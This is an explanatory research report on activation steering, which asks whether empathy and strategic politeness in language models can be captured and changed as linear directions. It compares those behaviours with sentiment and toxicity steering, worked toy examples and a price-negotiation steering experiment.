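# Whether empathy and strategic politeness can be steered as directions in a language model's activations

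## The assumption and how a direction is found and tested

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model generates text, a program adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state, which makes the text more cheerful, for example, or less toxic. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its internal states, so that moving a state along that direction produces more of the concept.

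Sentiment is the standard example of a property successfully captured as a direction. Empathy and strategic politeness (choosing how direct to be given one's goal, the listener and the stakes) look harder, and one claim in the literature is that they can't be decomposed this way at all because they vary with context. "Great film" is positive almost wherever it appears, but "You'll be fine" can comfort a friend before an exam and hurt the same friend after a diagnosis. What counts as empathic depends on the speaker's role, the earlier turns of the conversation and the stakes of the reply.

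### Who holds the assumption

In the March 2026 revision of *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) report steering experiments on emotional conversation and bargaining. They dispute what they call a widely held assumption, that the activation patterns of social behaviours depend too much on context for one direction to capture them. The only source they cite for this assumption is *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which they say puts social behaviours out of scope.

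Park and colleagues do not mention empathy, politeness or social behaviour in general in their main text, nor do they explicitly exclude them. They define a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. They consider only concepts with two values and specify each one with pairs of single words, such as "king" and "queen", that differ only in that concept. They tested 27 concepts on Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb tenses, plurals, capitals of countries and translation between languages. They do state that their analysis does not cover the activations of intermediate layers, where steering experiments usually intervene.

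No pair of words differs only in empathy, so it is fair to say that this framework cannot express empathy. That does not imply that empathy will be hard to steer. The one clear failure among the 27 concepts was a non-social one, the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats".

It is also unclear how widely people hold the assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) catalogues features that researchers have reported to be linearly represented, including sycophancy, deception, persuasion and refusal. Persuasion depends on role and stakes about as much as politeness does. Other researchers may well share the assumption, but the citation does not establish that they do. It seems best to treat the assumption as a plausible worry and ask what would confirm it.

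### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Chebrolu and colleagues steered, has 32 layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2). Each layer computes an output and adds it to this list instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 therefore stays in the total that all later layers compute from.

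After the last layer the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The score is the dot product of the final activation λ with that word's own vector γ: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The probability of a word y after a context x is then proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). It follows that the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal

λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)),

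and adding c times some vector u to λ changes those log-odds by exactly c times u · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). At this last step, then, steering is linear as a matter of algebra. When Park and colleagues gave the model the fragment "Long live the" and added a male-to-female vector, the most likely next word changed from "king" to "Queen" at the weakest strength they tried, and at higher strengths "king" dropped out of the top five.

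A vector added at an earlier layer is not guaranteed to behave the same way, because the remaining layers transform it non-linearly. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers the final layer, while experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle of the network. No one has fully explained this mismatch.

### The difference of means, worked through

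To find a direction, the usual recipe is to collect texts that show a behaviour and texts that lack it, run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations on texts with the behaviour and h⁻ for those on texts without it. Steering then replaces each activation h during generation with

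h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength.

Suppose an activation had two numbers rather than thousands. Two supportive replies have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two neutral ones have (1, 2) and (3, 4). The supportive average is (5, 2) and the neutral average is (2, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, −1). Partway through a new reply, the model's activation is (2, 4). With α = 1, the steered activation is (5, 3), which is close to the supportive examples. With α = 3, it is (11, 1), far beyond any of the four, so the later layers receive an activation unlike those that ordinary text produces. Strong steering can garble the output for this reason. Chebrolu and colleagues saw fluency collapse at the top of the range they tried.

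If the second number in v, the −1, tracks formality, then the supportive replies happened to be slightly less formal than the neutral ones, and the subtraction also kept that difference. Text steered with v would then come out less formal as well as more supportive. This off-target effect comes from the choice of examples and has nothing to do with empathy.

These choices vary considerably between studies. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 replies on each side and records only the last token of each. Chebrolu and colleagues average over all the tokens of as few as 11 texts per side, and with so few texts, accidents of wording are more likely to affect the vector. The studies also scale the strength α differently. In the first two, α multiplies the raw difference of means, so α = 1 moves the activation by exactly the gap between the two averages.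 Park and colleagues use values from 0.1 to 0.4, but they rescale the vector first, so their values can't be compared directly with those in the other two studies.

### What context would have to do

With the formula in hand, the worry about context splits into two quite different possibilities.

Context might determine only how much empathy a reply should show, while the direction for "more empathic" stays the same in every conversation. If so, one direction is enough. The early layers can compute the amount from the role, the previous turns and the stakes, and this amount sets how far along the direction the activation lies. A fixed α will add too much empathy in some conversations and too little in others, but the direction will still be right.

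Alternatively, the direction itself might change with the context. For example, more tact might mean a shift of (2, 0) with a stranger and (0, 2) with a close friend. Averaging over both kinds of conversation gives v = (1, 1), and in either kind, a step along v moves the activation as far at right angles to the correct direction as along it. If the two shifts were (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the average would be zero and the method would find no direction. Of the two possibilities, only this one would be a problem for steering with a single vector, and the reason Chebrolu and colleagues report (role, earlier turns, stakes) does not show which possibility holds.

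A behaviour can still be linear when its direction changes. The shifts (2, 0) and (0, 2) span a plane, and a behaviour can occupy a subspace like this, which contains all the combinations of several directions. Each combination still works by addition. People often confuse "linear" with "one-dimensional". *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), for instance, describes the hypothesis as the claim that concepts are one-dimensional subspaces.

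Days of the week show why the distinction matters. Engels and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues review, found that language models arrange the days in a circle. Two directions are enough to identify the day. But the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no fixed vector represents "the next day".

The circle also refutes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which every feature a network uses is a linear direction. Under the weak version, only some features are, so no result about empathy could refute it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues recommend stating each claim for a particular model, layer, feature and set of texts, and one of their examples shows how much the definition of the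 feature can matter. Nanda and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a model of the board game Othello. With the same model and board, the classifiers were 62 to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A failure to find a direction for "empathy" might likewise be due to how empathy was defined.

### Five tests

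A statement that empathy or politeness "decomposes into directions" can refer to at least five findings, and experimenters need different evidence for each.

To test *decodability*, the experimenter fits a linear classifier, or probe, to the activations and checks whether it can tell empathic replies from others in new text. In the toy example, the dot products with v are 11 and 15 for the supportive replies and 1 and 5 for the neutral ones, so any threshold between 5 and 11 separates them. A probe can succeed by detecting a different concept that is correlated with the intended one. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for one concept could pick up the other. A probe can also succeed when the model doesn't use the information. If the later layers computed only from the second number, a probe could still read the first even though it had no effect on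 the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and hold that probing alone cannot establish use.

*Change under addition* is tested by steering with the direction and measuring the behaviour before and after. A decodable direction doesn't necessarily pass this test, for a mathematical reason as well as the one just given. In Park and colleagues' framework, the vector that best measures a concept differs from the vector that changes it. Multiplying the measuring vector by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors gives the changing vector, and the two point the same way only in special cases. A direction taken straight from a probe can therefore measure a concept well but steer it badly, or change other concepts too.

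*Loss under ablation.* Here the experimenter takes the direction out of the activations and looks at whether the behaviour goes with it. The formula subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v / v · v) v

The fraction is 11/10 for the supportive reply (4, 1) and 1/10 for the neutral reply (1, 2), and both results are (0.7, 2.1). Later layers in this example therefore cannot distinguish the two replies. Adding the vector can show that it is sufficient to change the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model needs it. Addition can work even when ablation changes little, because the model may carry the same information along other directions or compute it again in a later layer. If ablation does make replies less empathic, the cause may be general damage to the text. Removing a random direction of the same kind and testing an unrelated ability help to rule that out.

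A behaviour may pass both the addition and ablation tests even if its components cannot be moved independently. To test for independence, experimenters also have to measure the components they did not try to change. Park and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of steering. When they steered along the male-to-female direction, the odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king", which differ only in capitalisation, stayed flat. They expect this only of concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and translation from English into French, where "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Translation into French and translation into Russian do not qualify, because a word cannot be in both languages.

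It is not clear which case applies to empathy. "This must be terrifying" both shows understanding and names a feeling, so steering one may shift the score for the other because of what the words mean, not because of the model's geometry. Geometry can also cause spillover, because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions, which interfere with each other slightly.

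Cosines alone can't show whether two directions represent independent concepts. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so even meaningless vectors should have a cosine near zero. Lee and colleagues cite this objection against earlier claims that perpendicular directions reveal independent concepts.

Another test is whether people perceive the change. Most of the scores in this field come from classifiers, word lists or other language models. An experimenter can move such a score, even one component at a time, without any reader noticing, or readers may notice only that the replies have become gushing. Ha and colleagues treat their automated scores as a learned stand-in for human annotation, and say that claims about perceived empathy would need human raters. Passing this test would not imply passing the others, because a one-line instruction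 to be kind can change how a reply feels to its reader without using a direction.

### Two kinds of empathy and the EPITOME scheme

Psychologists commonly distinguish affective empathy, which is responding to another person's feelings, from cognitive empathy, which is understanding the person's situation. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPITOME, a scheme based on this distinction for scoring written replies, developed with clinical psychologists. EPITOME scores three parts of empathy separately, each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). Emotional Reactions, the affective part, covers expressions of warmth, compassion or concern. Sharma and colleagues class the other two parts as cognitive. Interpretations covers statements of what the writer has inferred about the other person,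 and Explorations covers attempts to learn more about what that person feels.

Their own examples answer a post that reads "I am about to have an anxiety attack":

| Part | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

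A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", scores 0 on all three parts, however useful the advice. The scheme measures expressed empathy, which may differ from the empathy the recipient perceives. Measuring expressed empathy makes the scheme easy to apply to a language model, because a rater can give "I feel really sad for you" a 2 without deciding whether the model feels sad.

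Eight trained annotators scored 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from mental health forums on Reddit. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for this kind of judgement. The distribution of scores differs across the three parts. Strong Emotional Reactions are rare, at about 6% of replies. Interpretations are mostly either absent or strong, with 2,672 strong cases and only 293 weak ones. So if steering raises the average Interpretations score by 0.3, it has probably added an interpretation to about 15 in every hundred replies, rather than making every reply slightly more understanding.

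Experiments on language models rarely use human annotators at this scale and instead use classifiers trained on the EPITOME data. The original classifier assigned the right level of Interpretations to 87.5% of the TalkLife replies in its test, but a program that always answered 0 would do nearly as well, because 78% of the annotated TalkLife replies contain no interpretation. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025), which works with the Reddit part of the data, cites an earlier finding that models tend to ignore what the person seeking support wrote. This defect matters for a question about context, because a classifier that makes little use of the post may give "This must be terrifying" the same score of 2 under a post about a panic attack and under one about a birthday party.

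## Sentiment and toxicity as the standard of comparison

The effects of steering sentiment and toxicity are smaller and less consistent than sentiment's reputation as the easy case suggests, though some of the experiments behind that reputation have impressive results.

### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. They filled a film-review template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones. They recorded the activations at the adjective and used five methods to compute a direction from them, including the difference of means and the weights of a linear classifier. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the directions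 from these two methods had a cosine of 0.99. The lowest cosine between any two of the five directions was 0.73, while the cosine between a random direction and any of the five stayed below 0.03.

The sentiment direction also reflects simple context such as negation. "Doubt" is a negative word, but "Don't doubt it" is encouraging. In GPT-2, the activation at "doubt" starts on the negative side and has crossed to the positive side by layer 10. Tigges and colleagues measured activations for 27 negated phrases along the difference of means and found that 89% switched sides. The model therefore handles negation by moving the activation along a fixed direction. Steering empathy with one vector would also require context to move the activation along a fixed direction, but a listener's diagnosis is far more complex context than a neighbouring "don't".

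To check that the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues gave it an unfinished rave review and added increasingly negative multiples of the vector to its activations. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed more or less coherent. In a more controlled test, they replaced only the part of an activation lying along the direction with the corresponding part from a review of the opposite sentiment. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the difference-of-means direction reversed the model's answer on 82% of the template reviews, but on only 17% of real sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews with human labels. On those real sentences, a direction they had trained specifically to change the model's answer reversed 54%, and a random direction reversed under 1%.

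Even for sentiment, a difference-of-means vector built from tidy examples lost most of its effect on natural text, dropping from 82% to 17%. This matters for the rest of the report because most of the social experiments use the same method.

The ablation test used a larger Pythia model and Treebank sentences that the model already classified correctly. Removing the trained direction at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions instead caused a loss of less than 1%. Removing the trained direction only at the commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points, which suggests that the model stores a summary of each clause's sentiment at the punctuation.

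*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports that the middle layers of LLaMA models hold the most sentiment information, and that the last token is not consistently the most informative. The choice of layer and token to record can therefore matter a good deal. Ha and colleagues record only the last token of each empathic reply, so they may be missing part of the signal.

This ablation result comes from a test in which the model judges a review someone else wrote. Ablating empathy while a model composes a reply is a different and probably harder test, so results for empathy need not match the 76%.

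Tigges and colleagues also doubted that they had found one universal direction. They suspected it might split into several more specific ones, and that they had found only what these have in common. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) concluded that sentiment vectors capture patterns that generalise, but that the assumption of linearity holds only approximately.

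### Toxicity and the cost in fluency

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) builds each steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The vector is the raw difference between the two prompts' activations, multiplied by a steering strength that the experimenters usually searched for between 3 and 20. To test toxicity, they had models continue 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and scored the continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. To test sentiment, they had models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Disfluency here is perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, so lower is better.

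| Measure | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Disfluency, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | OPT 6.7B | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9, 13.8 |
| Toxicity | LLaMA-3 8B | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3, 6.7 |
| Positive review turned negative | OPT 6.7B | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0, 24.2 |
| Positive review turned negative | LLaMA-3 8B | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8, 8.6 |
| Negative review turned positive | OPT 6.7B | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4, 21.0 |
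| Negative review turned positive | LLaMA-3 8B | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1, 15.2 |

Steering reduced toxicity by 16% in OPT, an older model from Meta, but raised disfluency by 55%. In LLaMA-3, it reduced toxicity by only 5% and raised disfluency slightly. The sentiment shifts were larger, but most of the positive reviews didn't get a negative continuation, and OPT's disfluency more than doubled.

Steering towards a topic worked much better. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without it. Empathy could therefore seem unusually hard to steer if it is compared with weddings, but not if it is compared with toxicity in LLaMA-3.

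Turner and colleagues also present their method as better than prompting, which in their comparison raised OPT's toxicity to 0.200 with a disfluency of 54.3. The comparison is weak because it uses different sampling settings for the two methods. The prompting figures come from an earlier paper by Pei and colleagues, who let the model choose from its whole vocabulary at each step. Turner and colleagues restricted it to the most likely words, those making up the top 30% of the probability. This restriction alone makes text more predictable and lowers the disfluency score.

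### Steering that works backwards

A vector that works on average can still fail on some inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately, for 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B. Each input was a question with two possible answers, and the target answer was the one that showed the behaviour being steered. They computed a difference of means, added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 times its raw length, and recorded the log-odds of the target answer each time. They call the slope of a line fitted to these seven values steerability. A slope of 2 means that adding the vector once multiplies the odds of the target answer by about seven, while a negative slope means that adding it makes that answer less likely.

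Every dataset included inputs with a negative slope, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way, and in several datasets these made up almost half the inputs. Some of this was due to the position of the target answer rather than the behaviour. Steering worked better when the target answer was option B on a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was option A on a dataset about whether the model knows what it is. These differences remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the order of the options in the examples.

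The datasets that steered well in Llama mostly steered well in Qwen too (a rank correlation of 0.77), even though the two models differ in size and training. When the experimenters changed the instructions around the question, the vectors usually still worked, but somewhat less well. They transferred worst where the unsteered model behaved differently under the old and new instructions, though this correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama, −0.46 for Qwen). This is a problem for steering in practice, since people mostly want it for behaviour that a model does not already show.

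These results are limited evidence about coarse attributes such as sentiment and toxicity. The datasets cover personas, attitudes to AI risk, truthfulness and sycophancy, and choosing between two letters is very different from writing a reply. The results do show that steering can have the opposite of its intended effect even when there is no conversation to misread. A social vector that backfires on some inputs could also be failing for reasons other than misreading the conversation.

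Researchers can predict which steering vectors will be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector works more reliably when the activation differences between the paired examples point in directions close to its own, as measured by the average cosine between each pair's difference and the vector. In the earlier example of tact with strangers and with friends, the steering vector (1, 1) has a cosine of only 0.71 with each of the two shifts, whereas the cosine would be 1 if every conversation needed the same shift.

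This test of whether context changes the empathy direction takes little compute, and experimenters could run it before generating any replies. Chance differences in wording also lower the agreement, so low agreement alone is weak evidence that context changes the direction. It would be stronger evidence if agreement were higher for sentiment, measured on texts of similar length and variety.

### Removing a concept and leaving the rest alone

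Ablation has a problem similar to the fluency problem, since it can also change concepts other than its target. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby and colleagues propose two scores for any intervention on a model's activations. Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changes the model's representation of the target concept, and selectivity measures how little it changes the representations of other concepts. Both scores rely on probes. Suppose a probe for an unrelated concept gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 before the intervention and 0.5 and 0.5 after it. The probabilities have moved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.7, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7, or about 0.71.

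The two scores pull against each other. Doing nothing gives perfect selectivity, and wiping the whole activation would remove the target along with everything else. Canby and colleagues therefore combine them in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45, whereas the ordinary average of the two would be 0.6. An intervention that changes nothing scores 0.

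*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that collateral damage may explain an ablation's result when selectivity is low. This may be true of the sentiment ablation. Tigges and colleagues compared it with ablating random directions, but a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions usually carries very little of an activation, so removing one is nearly harmless. Their comparison shows that removing just any direction doesn't cause the same damage, but not whether the model could still identify the topic or formality of the reviews, for example.

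Some methods manage the trade-off better than others. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that achieved perfect completeness on Llama-3 8B and Pythia 70M, and was more reliable than three rival methods on all but one set of tests. The tests cover grammar, such as whether a pronoun agrees in number with its noun, where experimenters know which features can vary independently. They don't know this for empathy, so a selectivity score may penalise overlap that comes only from the meaning of the words.

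### Steering against prompting

Anyone who wants a kinder reply can ask for one, so a useful steering method has to compete with prompting. The main benchmark here is *AxBench* (2025), which tests whether a method can bring a given concept into a model's responses. Its main finding is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this, arguing from experiments on Google's Gemma 2 9B that sparse autoencoders can outperform the simple baselines.

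However, getting a concept into a response is easier than making the response empathetic. *AxBench* produces some of its example responses with a template that calls for text related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", whereas an incoherent condolence message would be worse than none.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) comes closer to the question about context, because it treats prompting as a kind of steering and studies how a prompt changes the activations. It finds that ordinary steering methods imitate prompting poorly, and proposes a method that keeps a single direction but calculates a separate strength for each token from the model's activations. On AxBench and at giving the model a persona, this method beat existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting. Prompting remained ahead on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.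 The paper's explanation is that complex instructions need more than one direction can express.

If empathy resembles a persona, varying the strength may be enough to correct a vector that adds too much in some places and too little in others. If it is closer to a detailed instruction ("be warm, but don't mention the diagnosis unless she does"), a single direction won't be enough at any strength. Testing only one strength can't distinguish these cases.

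### What a fair comparison requires

The fairest test would steer sentiment and empathy in the same model, using vectors derived from the same number of examples of similar length, and compare them at strengths that reduce fluency by the same amount. It would also report how often steering moved the output in the wrong direction and how well a one-line prompt works on the same inputs.

OPT turned 44.5% of negative reviews positive without steering, which left less room for improvement than when turning positive reviews negative. Steering added 12 percentage points for negative reviews and 26 for positive ones, or 21% and 31% of the largest possible gains. Chat models are already trained to be polite and supportive, so a small gain in empathy may also reflect a high starting score.

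If a sentiment vector backfired on 5% of inputs under these conditions and an empathy vector backfired on 40%, that would be good evidence that empathy is different from sentiment. Finding that an empathy vector works well in some conversations and badly in others is not good evidence of a difference, because vectors for much simpler properties are also inconsistent in this way.

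## Strategic politeness in price negotiation

How bluntly a buyer should ask for a discount depends on who the seller is and how large the discount is. Bargaining is therefore a good test of whether a single activation direction can capture a behaviour that varies with context. Chebrolu and colleagues steered a simulated buyer in a price negotiation and report that its language became more cooperative. Whether that counts as strategic politeness depends on how politeness is defined.

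### Face and the four strategies

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson first published the most influential account of politeness in 1978. It centers on face, a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish to be valued and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act freely and without imposition. Everyday speech threatens both, as when criticism threatens the hearer's positive face or a request threatens their negative face by creating some obligation to respond.

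Speakers can soften such a threat to different degrees. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises Brown and Levinson's four strategies, which run from direct to indirect. The messages in this table are invented.

| Strategy | What the speaker does | What a buyer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | Makes the request directly | "Take $120." |
| Positive politeness | Affirms the listener | "You've kept it beautifully. Shall we say $120?" |
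| Negative politeness | Plays down the imposition | "Sorry to ask, but could you possibly take $120?" |
| Off-record | Only hints | "I've got $120 on me." |

In politeness theory, the right strategy depends on how much power one party has over the other, how well they know each other and how much the speaker is asking for. Social roles matter too. Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020) point out in *Keeping Up Appearances* that a teacher who sets homework doesn't attack the student's negative face, even if the student is reluctant, because teachers have the right to set it. By the same reasoning, a plain offer probably threatens a seller's face very little on a website where everyone expects to haggle.

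Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024), in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, stress that a face threat depends on the speaker's intent rather than on particular words. They follow Brown and Levinson in treating even "you have a lovely smile" as an imposition, since the speaker assumes that the hearer wants the compliment. Dutt and colleagues start from the same theory but label compliments as support for the hearer's positive face. If specialists disagree about compliments, a steering vector made from "polite" and "impolite" examples will depend heavily on who chose them.

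### Politeness as a trade-off

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, mathematically model how speakers choose their words when they want to convey information, be kind and look good. The model predicted people's word choices in socially sensitive situations better than versions that left out some of these goals.

*The alignment model of indirect communication* gives the formula for a simpler version with two goals:

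U(u, s, γ) = γ · U_informative(u, s) + (1 − γ) · U_value(u, s)

Here u is what the speaker says and s is the true state of affairs, such as the quality of a friend's poem. The first term measures how well u conveys s, the second measures how much the literal meaning of u pleases the listener, and γ sets the balance between them. "It was not bad" is uninformative, because it fits poems of very different quality, but it can still have the highest total if the speaker also cares about the poet's feelings. Adding the third goal, with one weight for each, gives

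U = w₁ · U_inform + w₂ · U_kind + w₃ · U_appear

where U_appear is higher when the speaker comes across as both honest and kind. The model is probabilistic, so a message with a higher total is more likely, not certain.

Suppose a buyer thinks a bicycle is overpriced and weights the three goals at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One seller is a dealer clearing stock. The other mentions in the listing that the bicycle belonged to her late father. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

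| Seller | Message | Informs | Is kind | Looks good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | "That's too much." | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Dealer | "Is there any room on the price?" | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6.3 |
| Daughter | "That's too much." | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Daughter | "Is there any room on the price?" | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |

The buyer is blunt with the dealer and indirect with the daughter, although the weights are the same in both cases. Fixed weights can therefore produce behaviour that varies with context. This weakens the objection that politeness depends too much on context to be captured by a single direction. The direction might correspond to a weight, while the rest of the network processes the context.

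### What a politeness direction could change

In this model, a vector that makes a buyer "more polite" could be doing any of three things.

Steering could increase the rate of politeness markers such as thanks, apologies and hedges. The buyer would then make the same choice as before but add polite phrases, as in "Thanks for getting back to me! That's too much."

Steering could increase the weight on the listener's feelings. If the weights shifted to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the dealer's totals would be 6.8 for the blunt message and 7.1 for the indirect one, so the dealer would get the indirect message, as the daughter already did. A very high weight would produce praise for bad poems, which can be described as sycophancy.

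Steering could instead improve the rule that fits strategy to situation, which produces the scores in the table. A model that overlooked the father's death would use the dealer's scores for the daughter and tell her "That's too much." A better rule would correct this without making the model any softer with the dealer. Only improving this rule would make a model better at strategic politeness, since changing the weight would make its strategy kinder but not necessarily better suited to the situation.

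An experiment could separate the three using a task that Zhao and Hawkins (2025) adapted for language models from Yoon and colleagues in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. A character has given a performance worth between zero and three hearts, and a speaker who wants to be informative, kind or both comments on it. The speaker picks one of eight replies, made by combining "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". An experimenter could add a politeness vector at the same strength for every combination of hearts and goals, and also collect free comments on the same performances.

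A vector that only adds politeness markers would put more thanks and hedges into the free comments without changing the choices among the eight replies. A vector that raises the weight on kindness would shift the choices for poor performances from "was terrible" towards "wasn't terrible", but would hardly affect those for excellent ones, where the honest reply is already the kind one. Fitting the three weights to the choices before and after steering would show whether only this weight had changed. A vector that improves the rule for choosing replies would bring the choices closer to those people make, which would sometimes be blunter, so average politeness might not rise. Random vectors of the same length would show how far any disturbance of the model shifts the choices.

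Zhao and Hawkins measured how closely each model's choices tracked those of the human participants (Spearman correlation, where 1 means identical rank order). Llama 3.1 8B, the size that Chebrolu and colleagues steered, scored 0.11, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.17. The two 70-billion-parameter versions scored 0.66 and 0.73, and GPT-4o scored 0.75. The small models often failed to do the multiple-choice task, so their scores may understate what they represent internally. Still, it makes little sense to look for a direction that improves a rule in a model that shows few signs of having that rule.

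Making a model more polite can also be the wrong correction. When told only to be informative about a poor performance, people often said that it "was bad", while the larger models sometimes still softened their judgment. In free comments, the models overused hedging and other negative politeness, even where people preferred to be warm. Human judges still preferred the models' comments to other people's in 66% of comparisons, so people can like a model's comments even when it doesn't choose politeness strategies as people do.

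### The bargaining experiment

Chebrolu and colleagues took buyer-seller conversations from the CraigslistBargain dataset and kept those in which the seller had already lowered the price at least once. Llama 3.1 8B played the buyer and Mistral 7B played the seller. The researchers' method, STAR, chooses where in the network to add a difference of means. It does this by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the activation at each layer and token affects a chosen output. For strategic politeness, it selected layer 4 and all the prompt tokens. They set the steering strength to 2.5 times the raw difference of means.

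They compared the steered buyer with an unsteered buyer and one given written instructions. In the table, the politeness rows give the percentage of messages with each feature. Price improvement is the percentage by which the buyer beat the price in the original dialogue. The p-values compare steering with instructions.

| Measure | Unsteered | Instructed | Steered | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests | 11% | 24% | 37% | 0.001 |
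| Apologies | 8% | 18% | 31% | <0.001 |
| Directness | 48% | 30% | 19% | 0.004 |
| Hedges | 22% | 33% | 41% | 0.062 |
| Gratitude | 15% | 38% | 44% | 0.163 |
| Dismissiveness | 23% | 12% | 9% | 0.263 |
| Price improvement | −0.31% | 0.40% | 0.52% | 0.726 |
| Agreement rate | 3.50 | 4.08 | 4.20 | 0.947 |

The steered buyer's wording differs greatly from the unsteered buyer's, and all six politeness measures changed with p below 0.001, which is good evidence that adding the vector changes how the buyer writes. The evidence that the vector improves on instructions is weaker. The paper's main text presents the rises in gratitude and price improvement as gains over the instructed buyer, but neither difference is statistically significant. Instructions alone produced half of the rise in indirect requests and most of the rise in gratitude.

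Chebrolu and colleagues told the buyer to get the lowest price, give reasons, stay polite and be prepared to walk away, but not to be as polite as possible. Steering may have outperformed these instructions on apologies partly because apologizing isn't an obvious way to get a bargain. A plain request to be very polite would have been a fairer comparison for a politeness vector.

Steering improved the price by 0.83 percentage points relative to the unsteered buyer, or $1.66 on a $200 bicycle (p = 0.021 after correction for multiple tests). In longer exchanges, where the buyer spoke twice, the improvement rose from 0.25% to 0.71%, but this increase was not significant (p = 0.280). Agreement rates did not differ significantly in any comparison.

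Where the vector was added also made little difference. Adding it at every layer and token gave 33% indirect requests, 41% gratitude and 22% directness, close to the results for STAR. The two methods differed significantly only on hedges and apologies. Chebrolu and colleagues attribute the similarity to the way negotiation draws on the whole prompt, so that adding the vector everywhere happens to cover the right places. The similarity is equally consistent with a general shift in tone that doesn't depend on exactly where the vector is added.

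### Which behaviour did the vector capture?

According to the appendix, the vector in the single-turn test came from the *counter-offer* task rather than the strategic politeness task, so the headline result may not involve the politeness vector at all. The same description gives the layer as "2 or 4". Elsewhere, the appendix says the vector was applied to the last 15 token positions, while the main text says it was applied to all of them.

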